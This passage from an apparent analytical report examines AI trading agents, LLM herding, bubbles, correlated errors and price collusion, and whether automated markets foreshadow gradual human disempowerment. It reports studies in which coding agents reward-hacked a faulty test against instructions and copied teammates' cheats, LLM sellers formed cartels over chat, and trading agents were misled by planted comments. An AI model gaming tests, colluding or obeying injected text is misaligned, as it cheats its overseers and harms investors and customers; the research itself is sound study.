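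The brokers have been strictest about moving money. None of the launches Chmiel describes lets an agent deposit, withdraw or transfer a customer's funds. Charles Schwab, a much larger broker with $13.33 trillion of client assets, started a limited trial with one AI model in October under the same restriction. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) adds that Schwab blocks agents that try to sign in as the client without permission.

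A ban on withdrawals stops an agent from sending money to a thief, but the agent can still lose money in the market. Tomašev and colleagues list vulnerability to manipulation among the known flaws of today's agents. A fraudster who owns a rarely traded share could publish pages written to persuade agents that it is a bargain, then sell to them as their buying pushes up the price. The money would leave the agents' accounts through ordinary trades, which a withdrawal ban doesn't block. The separate account limits how much each customer can lose this way. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

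No regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents in retail accounts by June, according to Chmiel, and existing rules fit them awkwardly. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows the agent's suggestions is in much the same position as someone who asked the internet or a friend. But an agent can also place the order, which a friend usually does not do.

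These agents do not replace the older programs. Robinhood sends customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges, and the trading firms pay for them because private investors' orders seldom signal a wider move in the market. The Information points out that agents could raise or lower the value of these orders. If agents react to news faster than people do, trading firms will earn less from their orders and may pay less for them. If agents' strategies are easy to predict, the orders could be worth more, but the agents' habits would then mainly benefit the program on the other side of the trade rather than the customer.

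### Two kinds of agent standard in advertising

In advertising, companies have started to write standards for agents, and the two best-known differ in how fast the agents must act. IAB Tech Lab, which maintains OpenRTB, published one of them, the Agentic RTB Framework, for comment in November 2025. It lets one company run its software in a container, a self-contained package, on another company's servers, much as Bedrock Platform runs its bidding program inside Index Exchange. The software can propose changes to a bid request during the auction, and the host platform accepts or rejects them. The framework does not require a language model, and with only milliseconds available, the "agent" will usually be a specialised program of the older kind.

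The Ad Context Protocol, which a group of advertising technology companies launched in October 2025, builds on MCP and covers the slower work that comes before any auction. A buyer's agent can use it to describe a campaign in ordinary language, ask a seller's agent what ad space would suit the campaign, and set up the purchase. An advertiser's staff and a publisher's salespeople used to settle such deals, so agents could take over decisions here that bidding programs never made.

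A published standard shows what companies hope to sell, but it is poor evidence of how many ads agents actually buy. Shopping by agents has not gone far either. Breeden said in June that consumers had mainly used agents for recommendations and still made the purchases themselves, though technology and payment companies were working to automate that step.

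## Whether language-model agents act alike or collude

Breeden's worry that agents will respond alike to the same news describes only one of three ways in which separate programs can move together. In herding, a trader copies others against its own information. Correlated behaviour needs no copying, only shared models, data or instructions. In collusion, competitors keep prices away from the competitive level and profit from it. All three can look the same on a price chart, but an experimenter can tell them apart:

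| Behaviour | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | An agent's own research favours selling, but it buys because others are buying | Hide the other trades |
| Correlated behaviour | Two agents that can't see each other read the same article and sell | Vary the model, the news or the instructions |
| Collusion | Two market makers keep a four-cent spread, though either could win customers with three cents | Force one to offer three cents and watch the other |

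The remedies differ too. Making firms use different models might reduce correlated behaviour, but it would do little to stop two different models from matching each other's prices.

### Copying other traders

In a 2009 laboratory study, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal, white or blue, that was right 70% of the time, and could see the earlier trades. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran the study with four language models in place of the professionals: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

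In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders never profit from copying others. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase. If the next trader receives a bad clue, it cancels out the earlier buyer's good one, so the trader should value the asset at 50 and sell. The models followed their own clues in 61% of decisions, and the professionals did so in 46%.

In another version, the market maker assumes that traders probably know nothing and adjusts the price slowly. After two purchases the price is only about 58, but an informed trader with a bad clue should still value the asset at about 69, so they should buy. The models never copied others in this way, although it was the better choice in more than a third of their decisions. They followed their own clues 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

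The models' explanations suggest that this apparent independence comes from overlooking the information in earlier trades. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the model calculated the asset's value from its own clue alone. In one session, after a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, two agents bought even on a bad clue because they valued a 30% chance of 100 at 30.

When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, the models copied in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance, so agents might herd more outside the laboratory than the models did without guidance.

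The researchers also changed the colours to red for the good clue and green for the bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade in every decision, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. The agents made the same mistake without copying each other because they ran the same model, which associated green with good news.

Agents copy one another in other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Writing code to pass that test was cheating, and the instructions forbade it. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of each teammate's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round.

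The file was still empty in that round, so those agents could not have copied anyone. But the team instructions promised to accept any code that passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced the increase to that sentence. When agents working alone got the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Copying increased cheating further. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and labelling the cheat as rejected did little to reduce the copying.

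The difference is probably largely because the coding agents could open a finished method that had worked, while the trading agents had to infer something uncertain from a list of purchases, although Vaid also used newer models. A similar danger would arise in a market if a group of trading agents shared a log in which one agent's fake orders had made money. Vaid's experiments did not involve trading, so they show that agents can pick up forbidden methods from each other, but not how often trading agents would.

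### Bubbles

In a bubble, prices rise far above an asset's value, often because buyers hope to resell at a still higher price. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment known for producing bubbles among people. Traders start with four shares and 100 units of cash and trade for 30 rounds. Each round, a share pays an average dividend of 0.70 and cash earns 5% interest. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.70, a share is worth 14, and the experimenters buy shares back at that price at the end.

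In the 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 units from 14. Markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o typically stayed within one unit. By contrast, Grok-2 agents produced a bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5 agents produced a bubble that never burst, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents traded well below 14 for a time. Three other markets each combined four agents from each of six models. Two stayed near 14, but the third had a noticeable bubble.

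Henning and colleagues conclude that language-model traders are poor substitutes for people. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Adding language-model agents to a simulated market reproduced a pattern seen in real markets, where shares near their all-time high tend to have lower returns afterwards. Conventional simulated traders had not reproduced this pattern.

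The language-model agents also used less varied strategies than the human traders. That did no harm in this experiment, because anyone could work out the right price from the instructions with one division. Investors in a real company have no such formula, and a group that reasons alike could all settle on the same wrong value.

### Making the same mistake

Traders' mistakes, like those of Hadfield and Koh's AI shoppers, cancel out only if they are independent. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how independent language models are of one another. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then compared what was left across models.

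These remainders were more similar for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a regulator who counted only the number of suppliers could overestimate the variety in a market. The effect of similarity on a crowd of traders follows from a formula:

*variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²*

Here σ² is the variance of one model's remainder, ρ is the average correlation between models, and N is the number of models. Adding models shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding models could reduce the typical size of the average remainder by at most about 31%. With 100 independent models, it would fall by 90%.

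The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each of the seven models appears in six of the pairs. Less capable models may also correlate less with every other model because they act more randomly. The remainder includes any sensible reaction to analysts' views, so it is not always an error.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of a language model. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini 2.0 Flash model in separate markets. When the information was accurate, prices moved closer to the true value as the number of language-model traders grew. When every trader was a language model, the price was on average 1.3 to 2.1 away from the true value.

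In another test, every agent received eight comments each round saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the true value was 120 and the price was 100, agents that believed the comments calculated a value of 92–96 and sold, although they should have bought. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

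The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. It therefore partly measured whether agents follow instructions hidden in what they read, but someone trying to manipulate agents would write that kind of comment. The agents' tendency to reason alike, which had improved prices when the information was true, ruined them when it was false.

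### Identical agents that disagree

Agents running the same model can still act differently. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a run on an investment fund, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors can take out 1 unit now or stay for a later payoff. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1 unit. In one case, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Staying is the better choice if fewer than 20 withdraw.

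The researchers compared two kinds of investor. One was a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. It keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. The other investor was R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It received a description of the problem but no training on it.

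After 500,000 practice rounds, the Q-learning programs all withdrew when the fund's prospects were below a certain level and all stayed when prospects were above it. Thirty copies of R1 with identical instructions and the lowest randomness setting agreed when one choice was clearly better, but split when the right choice depended on what the others did. Some copies expected everyone to stay, while others planned for the worst case. Both lines of reasoning were defensible, but the copies had no information about which one the others would use.

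When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects, they all followed the same rule, withdrawing if their estimate fell below a calculated threshold. That rule is the only game-theoretic solution to this version of the problem. Varied information made the agents' reasoning more alike, even though in one case about half withdrew and half stayed.

The Q-learning programs had a different weakness, which appeared when Anand and colleagues replaced the payoff from staying with a gamble that had the same average value. The programs withdrew far too often, because each loss lowered the table entry for staying and they then rarely tried it again. R1 calculated the average, so its choices barely changed. In this experiment, language models were less prone to pointless runs than the older kind of program, but harder to predict.

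### Keeping prices away from the competitive level

The same trial-and-error learning can produce collusion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let Q-learning programs trade repeatedly on private information about an asset's value. Heavier buying pushes up the price and lowers the profit per share, so the traders would all earn more if they all traded less. In a two-trader version, they earn the most together when each trades about a quarter less than under competition, which raises profits by an eighth. But either trader could then gain by trading more.

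The programs learned to hold back from heavy trading without communicating, in two ways. If there is little random trading, a large price move reveals that someone has traded heavily. All the programs then trade heavily for a while, so none of them gains by being the first to do so. If there is a lot of random trading, the programs can't detect who traded heavily, but they still hold back because of a learning fault that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When a large order does badly by chance, the program records a low value for it in its table and seldom tries it again, so the value stays too low. In both cases other investors lose, because prices contain less information and trading becomes more expensive.

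Goldstein (2026) presented a follow-up at the European Central Bank's forum. In it, programs that plan ahead learned to push up a price together and then sell together, causing something like a crash.

Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* because the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point legally, since collusion cases depend mainly on evidence of an agreement. But investors who get worse prices lose the same amount with or without one. If there is no agreement to uncover, a regulator would have to change the conditions in which the programs learn or trade.

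Language models can also arrive at high prices, and much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and were given each other's past prices, but they could not communicate and were not told that the competitor was a program. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level.

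The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Agents whose instructions stressed profit together earned almost as much as a single monopolist would, while agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more set lower prices. The researchers also returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. Many economists had doubted that such behavior would happen in practice because Q-learning programs need long and costly training before they do anything similar, but a shop could set up a language-model agent in an afternoon.

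High prices alone do not prove collusion, because an agent might keep its price high because it misjudged the market. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) therefore tested how a competitor responds when a seller undercuts it. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its competitor's next price in the two markets. A seller maximizing only its profit that round would match roughly 30–45% of the cut. Matching all of it makes undercutting less attractive, which can allow competitors to hold a high price without an agreement.

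Of nine language-model sellers that had no special training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished undercutting, by matching the price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also cut its price by more than a profit-seeking competitor would. But it did the same when told to consider only the current round's profit, so Tran and Yu did not count this as punishment. Many of the other models' prices appeared to come from crude habits. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should not affect competition, prices moved relative to the competitive level in six of seven seller set-ups. In a separate trading market, the newer GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the competitive level.

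Fish and colleagues found that their results also hold for GPT-5.2. Their study and Tran and Yu's conflict less than they seem to. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and prices were still falling at the end of two of them. Average profit in their sessions was 14% above the competitive level, but eight sessions are too few to tell whether that was chance.

Training can also create collusion as a side effect. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a competitor that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When they paired it with a copy of itself, the two usually held prices near the monopoly level. In four of nine training runs, whichever copy cut its price by 10% lost money. Firms that bought the same pricing agent could end up with similarly high prices even though nobody had trained it to cooperate.

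None of these pricing agents could talk to each other. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, agents had an optional chat channel, and models from every major developer used it to form cartels. One proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round. Competition law covers explicit agreements of this kind, and an exchange could detect them by reading the messages. But messages don't reliably show how agents will act. When Tran and Yu allowed messages between traders that ran on a small model, most traders proposed acting together, but none punished a trader that deviated.

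### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings depends on whether the agents could calculate a right answer. In the bubble experiment they could, and the better models agreed on it. The fund experiment had two defensible answers, and copies of the same model split between them. When false comments led agents to a clear but wrong answer, they erred together. A regulator therefore can't infer how a thousand copies of a model would behave from how well one copy performs alone.

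Prompt wording also matters more than wording would in conventional software. One sentence about accepted code multiplied cheating, a few lines about profit raised prices, and a swap of two colours reversed one model's trades. Shared wording could therefore make agents act alike even if customers choose different models. If a broker suggests one wording for a morning trading routine, thousands of customers may use it unchanged.

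Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. The colour mistake had already disappeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there is little reason to expect a model released in late 2026 to produce the endless bubble seen with GPT-3.5. Correlation may be an exception, because Ross and colleagues found that it grows as models improve.

### What simulated markets leave out

Most of these simulated markets have a single asset and a fixed pricing rule. They have no order book, no competing exchanges and no professional firm looking for other traders' mistakes. If language-model agents all sold a share worth 120 for 100, such a firm would buy it, profiting at the agents' expense and limiting the mispricing. The simulations also mostly leave out borrowed money. When prices fall, lenders may demand repayment and force investors to sell, which would make a shared mistake worse.

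The simulated traders are also simplified. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most simulations permanently assign each agent to either judge value or follow price trends, though real investors may switch as a bubble grows. Researchers often vary the agents by describing different personalities in their instructions, but in tests for *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), extreme descriptions often overrode the market information and led to irrational trades. Each agent usually needs its own calls to the model, so large populations are expensive.

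The effect of agents acting alike also depends on how much money they hold. Robinhood's agent accounts held just over $250 million in October, about 0.03% of the value of US-listed shares traded on an average day in 2025. If every agent made the same mistake about a large company, other traders would barely notice. A small company is more exposed. If agents put 1% of that money into a share that normally trades $1 million a day, they would be buying two and a half times its usual daily volume.

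The experiments by Ross and colleagues also do not show whether language-model agents act more alike than the programs they might replace. They compared language models with random traders, which are independent by design, but existing trading programs can also act alike, as market makers' programs did when they withdrew together in 2010. Testing the third premise, that agents add little that is new in kind, requires comparing them with ordinary trading programs.

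BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) should provide some of the evidence on whether language-model agents act alike. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, is running the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will place rules-based and language-model asset managers in the same simulated market and compare how they divide money among investments. The researchers want to find out how the language-model managers interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make decisions more or less correlated. The project was still under way in June. Because it studies how asset managers choose investments, it will reveal more about investment strategy than about the fast programs that carry out the trades.

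## Whether the older markets are a precedent for gradual disempowerment

According to the fourth premise, algorithmic trading and real-time ad auctions are the real precedent for gradual disempowerment. A precedent can be proof that something is possible, an example of the same mechanism, or a guide to how likely it is to happen again. For instance, one collapsed bridge proves that bridges can collapse, but it is an example of metal fatigue only if fatigue caused the collapse, and we can't estimate from it what share of bridges will collapse.

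The older markets clearly show that people can hand every transaction in a major market to programs without anyone deciding that the whole market should work that way. Whether these markets are also an example of the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment depends on what the thesis takes that mechanism to be.

### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

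In the economy, much of this tie depends on wages. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies mostly sell to people who earned their money by working. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence as customers. Companies that insisted on human judgement would lose to faster and cheaper rivals, so the change could happen without anyone planning it. These losses of influence would also reinforce one another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes. In the end, people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and would effectively be unable to regain that ability.

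Kulveit and colleagues mention trading only among the "small amount of choices" already delegated, not as an early case of gradual disempowerment. They describe markets too fast for people as a possible future, in an extreme scenario where people have no meaningful part in economic decisions at any level. Share trading has been too fast for people for well over a decade, but people still decide, for example, that a pension fund will buy 50,000 shares. Of the five decision levels, programs have fully taken over only the single transaction, though they have also taken over parts of others.

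If the same mechanism were at work in the older markets, we would expect to find that people left, that their work had kept the market useful to others, that results got worse without them, and that the change is hard to reverse.

### The people who left

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is the clearest test, because its people worked in one place. A broker on the trading floor carried a customer's order to the spot where the share was traded, and dealt there with other brokers and the specialist, the market maker assigned to that share. "When you walked into the crowd you could assess supply and demand," one broker recalled in Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013).

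In October 2006 the NYSE launched a system that let customers bypass the floor, starting with two stocks. *Will NYSE traders leave the floor?* (Scott, 2006) described a veteran broker who already sounded gloomy. Six months later UBS announced that it would cut 23 of its 30 floor staff, according to WatersTechnology's *UBS Cuts NYSE Floor Staff* (2007). The proportion of trades involving specialists fell from one in seven to one in 30 within five years, according to Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800*.

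About 5,000 people worked on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) trading floor at its height, according to an interview in Blue Mountain Eagle's *Why the NYSE Trading Floor Is a Lot Quieter These Days*. Of these, 1,366 held trading licences and the rest supported them. Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010) reports 3,000 people there around the year 2000 and 1,500 in May 2010. About 500 remained by March 2020, according to Markets Media.

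Competition drove much of the move away from floor trading, as the gradual disempowerment thesis would predict. The NYSE's share of American trades fell from more than three-quarters to a third between 2005 and 2009, while all-electronic exchanges grew. If the NYSE had kept more of its trading on the floor, it would have lost still more customers.

In advertising, programs took over a different kind of work, the sale of leftover space that publishers had sold in bulk to middlemen. They also began selling single ad views, which were too small for people to sell by hand. At a wage of $30 an hour, one minute of a salesperson's time costs 50 cents, as much as about 150 views at a third of a cent each. Staff still negotiate sponsorships and other direct deals.

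### Whose interests the floor served

There is some evidence that floor staff kept the market useful to others. Specialists had a duty to keep trading orderly, and brokers used their judgement to make large purchases a little at a time. Daniel Beunza, a researcher who spent years shadowing NYSE traders, believes that removing floor staff is a mistake. In the Financial Markets Group's *Why floor trading should be preserved*, he argues that people can make sense of situations in a way that computers can't.

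But the exchange's dependence on the people who worked on its floor mainly protected those people. According to the SEC Historical Society, the exchange was a membership organisation until 2006. Euromoney's *Exchanges* describes the specialists' business as an exclusive and powerful club. Human market makers also charged investors more than programs do now. An institution that needs particular people has to serve them, and others benefit only if their interests coincide. The wage argument works for a whole economy because workers and customers are largely the same people, but on the trading floor a market maker earned more when a customer paid more.

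The specialists' duty also continued after the exchange replaced them in 2008 with designated market makers, firms that must quote prices in return for trading privileges. The duty applies to the firm whether a person or a program does the quoting. In this case, a rule did part of what human labour does according to the gradual disempowerment thesis.

Publishers' sales staff had some reason to turn away a misleading ad, because it could drive readers away. Software can do the same with a list of blocked advertisers. Publishers' influence probably depended more on advertisers having to pay a newspaper to reach its readers. Once bid requests described individual readers, advertisers could look for the same people on cheaper pages. Publishers lost influence as a result, and would have even if people had still handled every sale.

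### What investors pay now

Trading costs fell as algorithmic trading grew, but so much else changed that the trend alone is weak evidence that algorithms lowered them. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) makes a better comparison, using a change that the NYSE introduced in stages. Clerks on the exchange floor used to type in each share's best bid and offer. In 2003 software began to publish them whenever the order book changed, which gave trading programs much fresher prices. The exchange started with six large shares on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on 27 May. Until then, the researchers could compare shares that had the software with shares that were still waiting for it.

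The researchers followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active fifth, an increase unlikely to have come from people typing faster. The researchers measured trading costs by the effective half-spread, the gap between the price a customer gets and the midpoint of the best bid and offer. For the largest fifth of stocks, it fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The average for such stocks in 2001–2005 was 3.67 basis points, so a pension fund buying $5 million of shares would have saved about $85 out of $1,835. The half-spread for the smallest companies' stocks showed no reliable change.

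Market makers gained more than customers did. In the main estimate for the largest shares, a given increase in algorithmic trading cut market makers' losses to better-timed orders by 0.53 basis points. Customers received 0.18 basis points of that in lower costs, and market makers kept the other 0.35.

Hendershott and colleagues explain this with a small model. Suppose a share is worth $100, and two pieces of news will each move its value up or down by 5 cents. A human market maker who can't afford to check the first piece protects himself by bidding $99.90 and offering at $100.10. If the two moves cancel out, the share is worth $100 again, but a seller who would accept $99.97 finds only the $99.90 bid and does not trade.

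A program that reads the first piece of news at no cost can do better. If the value has risen to $100.05, it cannot end below $100, so the program can safely bid $99.97. If the second move is down, the seller takes the bid, and the program earns 3 cents on a trade that people would have missed. If several programs had read the news, they would have bid the price up toward $100, and the seller would have gained instead. The researchers suspect too few good programs were competing in 2003.

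The published version, by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), also concludes that algorithmic trading made shares in large companies cheaper to trade. But the experiment covers an early stage of automation, when specialists still executed most trades by hand. More up-to-date prices may also have helped human traders, in which case the programs did not cause all of the improvement.

Costs are lower still in later data. *Overestimated effective spreads* (2025), which uses 2015 trading volumes, puts the effective spread for S&P 500 companies at 1.30–1.47 basis points. Even if these are half-spreads, the pension fund would pay at most about $735, less than half the earlier figure. The spread does not include the price rise that a large order causes, and faster computers and competing exchanges probably account for some of the fall. Still, most investors in large companies did not get a worse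 deal when people stopped handling individual trades.

However, the last floor traders may have been worth keeping. The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic, and *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared affected shares with others. Spreads widened, and pricing errors grew by 2–6%, according to UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. Roesch attributes this to the loss of people who pass on information that electronic systems cannot, and whom clients can give some latitude. By 2020 the floor mostly handled large or complicated orders, so the result does not show that people would do better on ordinary ones.

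The closing auction, which sets each share's official price for the day, is evidence against the floor. *Vestigial Tails?* compares the prices that exchanges announce shortly before the auction with the final ones. Until five minutes before the close, when the NYSE starts including floor brokers' orders, its announcements were off by more than 105 basis points, compared with 10 at Nasdaq, which has no floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) describes research by Hu and Murphy that found the NYSE's announcements became more accurate while the floor was closed. The exchange's rules give the floor the privilege of late orders, which leaves everyone else with worse information.

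Ad auctions fit the gradual disempowerment thesis better than algorithmic trading does. Advertisers paid for ads that were shown to bots or placed on worthless pages, and readers lost privacy. But automation also let small companies advertise and helped fund free articles, so its effects on advertising were mixed too.

### Whether people could take over again

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a strict test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it.

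The NYSE reopened its floor on 26 May 2020 with a fraction of its traders, which ended a two-month closure but left two decades of automation in place. If 5,000 people, the floor's peak headcount, made all 112 million daily trades in American shares, each would make about one trade a second from opening to close. A market run by people would need fewer trades, since much of today's volume is resale and small slices of large orders. But firms would still have to train thousands of people for work that hardly anyone does now.

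*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such losses could become permanent. Institutions come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, and people lose the capacity to do the work and eventually can't contest the results. The trading floor fits the first steps quite well but not the last, because people can regain influence over a market without getting their old jobs back. Regulators could never have matched a trading program's speed, but they still imposed price bands on all trading programs, and those bands became a permanent rule in April 2019, according to NYSE's *Trading Hours*.

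People can also switch off part of a machine-run market. When a technical fault stopped trading on the NYSE for several hours in July 2015, other exchanges kept trading NYSE-listed shares. The SEC (2016) found that the average quoted spread in those shares widened by 47%, while the spread in Nasdaq-listed shares hardly changed. Investors could bear higher trading costs for an afternoon, but stopping every exchange would be far harder.

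Advertisers can regain control more easily, because they can restrict their programs to a short list of sites or negotiate with publishers directly. Publishers that depended on Google's ad server had much less choice. Readers cannot recover data that bidders have already copied. This harm is permanent, but control is not permanently lost, because lawmakers could still stop further broadcasts of their data.

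### The market as a runaway machine

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues in *Our Skynet Moment* that the financial market is an AI that people have already built, and that it is hostile to them. The title refers to Skynet, the AI that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. O'Reilly calls the market a hybrid intelligence, made up of many people and programs that all respond to the same score, the share price.

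In O'Reilly's account, the trouble began when people chose to judge companies by their returns to shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits. Later readers of a 1976 paper by Jensen and Meckling concluded that companies should pay managers mostly in shares. In 1981 the head of General Electric announced that the company would sell or close any business that wasn't first or second in its market. From 2004 to 2013, large American companies spent 51% of their profits on buying back their own shares and 35% on dividends, which left 14% to reinvest. O'Reilly repeats a story about a chief executive who wept as she described how investors punished her for pursuing social goals.

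This is a serious case for the precedent, because it shows how an institution could drift towards a result that nobody in it wants. But the drift O'Reilly describes began long before high-frequency trading, when people still did the work. He blames the goal and writes of the hostile future that "we chose it ourselves". If he is right, human labour did not keep the market serving people, which counts against a central part of the gradual disempowerment thesis. His account fits better with another claim by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI would pursue existing bad incentives more effectively.

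The economic damage is also open to dispute. O'Reilly reports that wages fell from nearly 54% of American GDP in 1970 to 44% in 2013, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60%. The two figures probably count different kinds of pay, but the choice between them matters a great deal for any claim that disempowerment has begun.

In *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes that the American share market changed after 1995 from a mixture of people and machines into machines dealing with machines. People were "deliberately cut out of the circuit" because they were too slow. She argues that people set up the programs but do not control how the programs operate and change as they compete. She adds that high-frequency traders live off other investors and do little for the market's original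 purpose of raising money for companies.

Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She cites an estimate that investors held a share for an average of four years after the Second World War, but only 22 seconds by 2011. If that were true of all shares, each would change hands more than 1,000 times a day. The estimate can only describe the shares that fast traders pass around, and most shares stay with their owners. She also cites a rise in very brief crashes, from 254 in 2006 to 4,065 in 2008, as new American trading rules took effect. The rules may well have contributed, but so may the financial crisis of 2008.

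Her best example is two Amazon sellers whose programs priced the same book about flies. One program always charged 1.27 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.998 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%, and after roughly 50 rounds it had gone from $199 to nearly $24 million. Both programs worked as intended, but together they produced an absurd price. However, no reader had to pay it, and the sellers would earn nothing from the book without buyers.

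### What people outside the market still control

The parallel is limited for several reasons, and the flies example illustrates one of them, final demand. An ad auction depends on somebody buying the advertised product, and share trading depends on people who want a pension. If these people stop paying, the programs' owners lose money. The programs in these older markets spend people's money for human purposes, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy in which AI systems control the spending themselves.

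The programs also have human owners, so the profits go to people. This does not protect everyone, since, as O'Reilly points out, little more than half of Americans own any shares and a small minority own most of them. Even if everyone owned an equal portion, people could still lose influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder future in which people live well from their investments while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Pension fund members are already fairly close to this, because they own the shares but have little say in which ones the fund buys.

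Both markets are also narrow. At the margins estimated earlier, market makers' revenue from American shares is well under 1% of GDP. A floor broker who lost his job could look for another in an economy that still needed people, and he kept his vote. The thesis is about a world in which such alternatives disappear at the same time, so the loss of a few thousand jobs is not a test of it.

Outsiders can also undo or punish what programs do. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, and an American court ordered Google to change its auctions. These powers are uneven, since most of Knight Capital's trades stood and the publishers' case took years. They depend on judges and exchange staff who can act without the programs' approval.

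### Whether people push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that theories of gradual disempowerment underestimate resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it, and that the society they describe slides toward disaster with hardly any organised opposition. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI. He also expects countries to respond differently because their laws and institutions differ. He adds that people who expect the most capable AI might act before it exists and so change how it develops.

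The older markets partly support his view, because delegation in them did not lead only to more delegation. Regulators introduced price bands after the flash crash, advertisers cut their spending on worthless sites, and competitors invented header bidding. European and American authorities also disagreed about what to do with Google.

But the corrections came mainly when someone with money and expertise was losing enough to notice. Readers have had much less success. In 2018 campaigners complained that ad auctions broadcast personal data, and the auctions still do. Large protests don't necessarily help either. In 2011 the Occupy movement, which began near Wall Street, spread to 951 cities within weeks, according to O'Reilly. The protesters were angry about bailouts, debt and inequality, and share trading remained automated.

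Jedlička offers historical parallels as illustrations and does not specify when resistance would be strong enough. Lock-in, one of his own mechanisms, weakens his argument because early choices can become too hard to reverse. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it.

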